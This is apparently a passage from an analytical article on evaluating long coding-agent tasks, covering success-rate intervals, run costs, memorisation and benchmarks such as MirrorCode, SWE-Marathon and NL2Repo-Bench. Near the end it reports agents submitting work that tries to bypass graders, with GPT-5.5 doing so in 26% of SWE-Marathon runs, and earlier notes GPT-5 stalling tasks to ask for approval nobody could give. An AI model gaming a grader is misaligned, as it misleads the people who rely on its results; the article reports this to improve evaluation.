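Framework rewrites contain similar traps. ChartMuseum, a server in SWE Refactor Bench, accepts uploads in two forms and uses a header to tell them apart. Its old framework, Gin, reads the header's type up to the first space or semicolon, but one agent's port stopped only at a semicolon. An extra space in the header therefore sent an upload to the wrong part of the program. The fix might have added one character to the agent's code, but the agent would have had to notice how Gin reads a header.

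## Cost, repeat runs and memorised code

Even a complete record of one run doesn't show how often the agent would succeed on repeat runs. Magik published one successful port of LibreCAD, and most published game demos also show one result per prompt.

### What one success proves

A confidence interval is a range of success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The 95% Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, includes every rate whose expected result is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. If an agent succeeds in all *n* runs, the lower end of this interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For one success in one run, the interval is about 21% to 100%.

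| Runs, all successful | 95% Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21–100% |
| 3 | 44–100% |
| 5 | 57–100% |
| 10 | 72–100% |
| 20 | 84–100% |

The 21% lower bound may be too high for a single run, because the Wilson formula is an approximation. A stricter exact method puts it at 2.5%, or one finished port in 40 attempts. An agent with that success rate will occasionally finish a port on its first attempt.

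One success proves that the job is possible for that agent with the help it had. A single port of a desktop CAD program to the browser, for example, refutes the claim that no agent can do it, but it's a poor basis for planning a project.

The interval also assumes that the tester would have published the run whatever the result. If nine failed attempts went unpublished, the real result is one success in ten, and the interval falls to about 2–40%. In Magik's port, a person also gave some guidance, so any success rate would describe GLM-5.2 and Magik together.

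A tester who runs a task several times must decide what counts as success. On its software-engineering leaderboard, Snorkel AI (2026) reports how often each model solves a task on all three trials, on a single trial, and on at least one of three. An agent with a 50% chance of solving any task on each trial would score 12.5%, 50% and 87.5%. The highest figure is useful to someone who can easily check three results and keep the best. Checking a port takes a lot of work, so the single-trial figure is usually the better guide.

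### Five accepted ports against four

SWE Refactor Bench has the same problem on a larger scale. Hong and colleagues ran each configuration once on each of the 20 tasks, and a port was accepted only if it passed an audit, fixed checks and six adversarial agents. Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting (xhigh) had the most accepted ports, with five. Two configurations tied for second with four.

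| Configuration | Accepted out of 20 | 95% interval | Cost of 20 tasks | Cost per accepted port |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 5 | 11–47% | $1,498 | $300 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 4 | 8–42% | $1,114 | $279 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 4 | 8–42% | $2,870 | $718 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, max | 2 | 3–30% | $290 | $145 |

The intervals for five and four successes overlap almost completely. If the true rates were 25% and 20%, a tester would need about 1,100 independent runs of each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For Opus 5 at xhigh and GPT-5.6 Sol at max, these runs would cost about $240,000.

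The results at other effort settings also look noisy. From the lowest setting to the highest, Opus 5 had 2, 2, 4, 5 and 3 ports accepted, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4. More reasoning may help up to a point, but luck could easily explain Opus 5's drop from 5 to 3 at its highest setting.

Comparing each model at its best setting also favours models tested at more settings, because each setting is another chance to get a good result. GPT-5.6 Sol had six settings, Opus 5 had five, and Kimi K3 had one. This is a mild form of the bias that comes from publishing only the best of many game demos, although Hong and colleagues publish every result.

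Combining all the settings gives stronger evidence that Opus 5 is better at these ports. Opus 5 had 16 of 100 runs accepted (interval 10–24%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 5 of 120 (2–9%). These intervals are somewhat too narrow because each model attempted the same 20 tasks several times. GPT-5.6 Sol's total also includes 20 runs with its effort set to "none".

### Why different tasks complicate the interval

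The Wilson formula assumes that the 20 runs are independent and have the same chance of success, but some ports are far harder for agents than others. If an agent always succeeds on five of the tasks and always fails on the other 15, repeating the whole test would give exactly five successes every time, yet the formula would still give an interval of 11–47%.

If the agent's chance of success on task *i* is *pᵢ*, the variance of its total over a fixed set of tasks is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With a 25% chance on each of 20 tasks, the standard deviation is about 1.9 ports. The standard deviation shrinks as the chances vary more around the same average, so the interval tends to overstate how much the score would change if the agent repeated the same tasks.

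It may also understate the uncertainty about other ports. Hong and colleagues chose well-known infrastructure projects, so the tasks aren't a random sample of the programs people want to port. Five successes out of 20 are therefore weak evidence about the chance of success with a particular CAD program.

Two agents with the same total may also succeed on different tasks. If three of Opus 5's five accepted ports were on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol also completed, only three tasks would separate the models. Only Opus 5 would have completed two of these, and only GPT-5.6 Sol the third. Testers should therefore publish the result for each task so that readers can make this comparison.

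For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks gives a better estimate of general ability than repeating existing ones, because a second run on cmark doesn't show how well the agent would port SQLite. One run on each of 20 tasks is therefore a sensible way to compare models. But someone who wants to know whether an agent can port one particular program needs to run that port several times.

Some benchmarks run long tasks several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* has 34 tasks, including reimplementing Git in the language Zig. It allows up to 20 hours per task, and every model attempts each one five times. SWE-Marathon also uses five attempts per task. Desai and colleagues warn that "one or two seeds are not enough" to distinguish small differences on such long tasks, because random choices by the model and variations in tool output can change the course of a run.

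### The price of another run

Opus 5 at xhigh cost an average of $74.90 per task in SWE Refactor Bench, so one pass through all 20 tasks cost $1,498 and five passes would cost about $7,500. At the published averages, the agents' 520 runs cost about $12,700 in total, not counting the cost of the agents that graded the results.

Game prompts are much cheaper to repeat than ports. Even at $21 a run, the cost of Opus 5's strategy game in Rašić's collection, a tester could run the prompt about 71 times for the price of one pass through the ports. If half of those games worked, the interval would be about 39–61%, narrower than that for the 20 ports.

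Other short coding tasks cost even less. Ruby on Rails (2026) tested models on 21 tasks, with 63 runs per model. The runs cost $75 in total for Claude Fable 5.1, $120 for Opus 5 and $146 for Fable 5, or between $1.19 and $2.32 per run. At these prices, it is hard to justify comparing models on one run per prompt.

Grading reduces the advantage of games, though. Playing each of the 71 strategy games for 20 minutes would take nearly 24 hours. The fixed checks for a port take a long time to prepare, but a tester can reuse them for every run.

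The average cost of a long run can also be a poor guide to what the next one will cost. Attempts in SWE-Marathon used a median of 7.6 million tokens, but the average was 27.2 million and the largest used 877 million. Desai and colleagues report that individual attempts can cost hundreds of dollars and that a full round of testing can cost tens of thousands.

Token use depends heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Most of the tokens were earlier instructions and tool results that the harness resent to the model on every call. The model's output made up about 0.5% of the total.

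Attempts that used more tokens weren't more successful either. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Agents that are stuck keep using tokens, so a tester needs to set a limit before the run, apply it to every agent, and report how many runs reached it.

### MirrorCode and the 19-day run

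MirrorCode, developed by Epoch AI and METR, gives agents enough time and money for a serious attempt at a large program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in June. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing command-line programs without seeing their source code. One is Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code (Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026).

The agent can run the original program with any arguments and observe the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't download the source or use other people's libraries.

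Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the new version must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. Grading runs on a separate system without the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting a wrapper around it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

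Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an obscure case in a command for editing dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's strict rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks in the launch results, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs, such as a tool that generates identifiers. None fully rebuilt a large one, though unsuccessful versions typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

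The 19-day run cost $2,600. It was on one of the largest tasks, so it presumably didn't produce a complete solution. Judging whether the last two weeks were productive would require knowing how many tests the program passed each day, not just how long the run lasted.

The regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks than the launch results. It leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages each, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each of these 30 tasks gets three attempts, each limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. The 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit. Launch and leaderboard scores therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

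A model needs 90 attempts, six at each of 15 programs, to get a place on this leaderboard. If each attempt cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $22,600. The result would still depend on only 15 programs, and an agent that misunderstands one of them could fail all six attempts at it.

### Memorised games and memorised programs

Repeat runs don't rule out memorisation, since a model that has memorised the code for Snake will succeed every time. Small browser games are especially likely to be memorised, because many versions are public and each can fit in one short file.

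Open-source programs are in the training data too. In a platform port, the danger is that the agent remembers somebody else's port. It gains little from remembering the original source, which it already has. For the SWE-Marathon task of rewriting Kubernetes in Rust, Desai and colleagues cite an existing public Rust version. For the task of rebuilding the web framework Next.js, they cite Cloudflare's account of doing the same job with AI in a week.

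Fourteen of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks allow internet access. The benchmark's reviewers look for ways a model could retrieve a solution online, but cutting off the internet or blocking a website can't remove code the model has already learned.

Memorisation matters most in a reimplementation, where the agent isn't supposed to have the source code. In MirrorCode, agents rebuilt several programs that Epoch AI's memorisation screen hadn't flagged and failed on some that it had. This is good evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain the scores.

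If agents do no better on memorised programs than on unfamiliar ones, that doesn't show that memorisation made no difference. The programs that models have memorised best may be the famous ones, which may also be larger and harder to rebuild. Having memorised part of such a program could raise an agent's chance of success from, for example, 5% to 20%, and the agent would still usually fail. A better comparison would match memorised and unfamiliar programs by size and difficulty.

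A screen for memorised code can also miss more general knowledge. A model might be unable to recite any file from gotree but still know how similar programs represent evolutionary trees and which unusual inputs cause problems. Human experts use such knowledge too, so it isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. But an agent with this knowledge would find an obscure in-house program harder than its MirrorCode score suggests. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measures to carry over to unseen code, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

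Writing in Ada should make direct copying harder, since models have seen relatively little Ada code. But a model can memorise a program's structure and reproduce it in another language. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those tasks. This helps less if the code was already public, because models may have memorised it.

To check for memorisation, a tester could change the original program's behaviour in ten arbitrary places, such as the order of a list or the rounding of a number, and update the documentation to match before recording the expected output. An agent that works from what it observes should reproduce the changes. If its version repeatedly follows the public program instead, the agent is probably relying on memory.

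The same method works for a game. The prompt could specify that each number in Minesweeper counts only the mines above, below, left and right of the square. If the finished game also counts diagonal neighbours, the agent has followed the familiar rule instead of the prompt. The cause could be carelessness or memory, but either would be a problem in a long project.

### Do long tasks separate models that short ones don't?

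Long tasks should separate models better because small differences in per-step accuracy compound. Suppose one agent gets 99.9% of steps right and another 99.5%, and neither can recover from a mistake. The first finishes a ten-step task 99% of the time and the second 95%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a few runs. On a 500-step task, the rates fall to 61% and 8%. But at 5,000 steps both almost always fail, so a task can also be too long to separate them.

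*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has 104 tasks. In each, the agent starts with an empty folder and one requirements document, from which it must build a complete Python library. The documents average about 18,800 tokens. The score is the share of the original library's tests that the new version passes.

In December 2025, most agents passed well under 40% of the tests. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 40.2%, and no model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines to 25.1% on those of at least 4,000. The libraries were public, but the agents evidently couldn't rebuild them from memory alone.

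The models' scores differed partly because some stopped working sooner than others. GPT-5 scored 21.7% and often stopped to ask whether it should proceed, although nobody was there to answer. It ended 84.5% of its tasks without declaring them finished. A short demo would rarely reveal this habit, because an agent can often complete a small game before stopping to ask.

By November 2026, the scores were much higher. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists results for the same models on NL2Repo-Bench and several tests of shorter work. The shorter tests include SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which consist of repairs to existing projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks.

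| Model | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.2 | 64.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9 | 85.6 | 67.7 | 86.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1 | 82.6 | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 42.1 | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5 | 80.6 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
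| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4 | 80.6 | 54.2 | 70.3 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified but 18.5 points apart on NL2Repo-Bench. This gap is unlikely to be luck, because even if every library scored either 0 or 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points. Lower in the table, five models within 2.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified are also spread over 15.5 points on NL2Repo-Bench.

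Difficulty could also be a cause, alongside length. SWE-bench Verified is now too easy to separate the leading models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts Opus 5 at 97%, with an average of less than ten minutes per repair. SWE-bench Pro also consists of repairs, but harder ones, and the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on it differ by 14.6 points.

Tasks with more steps don't necessarily separate models better either. Desai and colleagues give a median of 824 steps for Terminal-Bench and 583 for SWE-bench Pro, yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only 0.3 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1. To separate the leading models, a test seems to need tasks hard enough for those models to fail fairly often, and making tasks longer is only one way to make them harder.

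The harness may also explain some of the gap. The November evaluation used Claude Code, which may suit Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's. In December 2025, Sonnet 4.5's score varied by only about one point across three harnesses, but other models' scores may vary more.

Training can also raise a score on one kind of long task without doing nearly as much for others. *From Repositories to Training Environments* trained a small Qwen model on thousands of exercises in rebuilding libraries, leaving out repositories from established benchmarks. The model's NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 23.8 to 46.4, slightly above GPT-5.5's. Judged by that benchmark alone, the two models would seem equally capable, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the Qwen model scored only 40.5, compared with 73.8 for GPT-5.5.

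SWE-Marathon has the opposite problem to SWE-bench Verified, because its scores are crowded near the bottom. None of its 13 configurations passed more than 30% of attempts. With 100 attempts per configuration, a score of 30% has a confidence interval of about 22–40%, before accounting for repeated attempts at the same tasks, so models with similar scores are hard to rank.

But the long attempts revealed large differences in behaviour. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses found across the models. A casual game demo gives a model little reason to cheat and includes no systematic check for cheating, so it probably wouldn't reveal this difference.

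*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a different kind of long task. Each model built 12 business applications from scratch, such as versions of Calendly and Shopify, with three attempts at each. Average scores ranged from 27% for GLM-5.2 to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The top four models scored within nine points of one another, so the test was better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strongest.

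The applications looked more complete than they were. Models passed 79% of the tests for logging in but 50% of those for handling simultaneous actions. In 22 of 24 Shopify attempts, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. Someone trying the shop alone would not see this fault. A short demo can therefore make two models look equal, because both can build the interface even if one is worse at the harder logic behind it.

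The most direct way to compare games with ports would be to give the same models both kinds of task in the same harness, but WebGameBench, GameCraft-Bench, MirrorCode and SWE Refactor Bench each cover only one kind. Two models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, appear in both game benchmarks and in MirrorCode's launch results. Opus 4.7 led in all three, by 13 points in usable browser games, two in the Godot games and 12 in rebuilt programs. For this pair, carefully graded browser games showed much the same gap as long reimplementations, but one pair is far too few to establish a pattern.

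*GameReplica* (2026) combines features of both kinds of test by having agents replicate games they can see only as pixels, then grading the results against the originals. A tester could do something similar with a small open-source game, asking some agents to port it and others to rebuild it from playing it. If the models ranked the same way on both tasks over repeated runs, the cheaper task would be enough for most comparisons.
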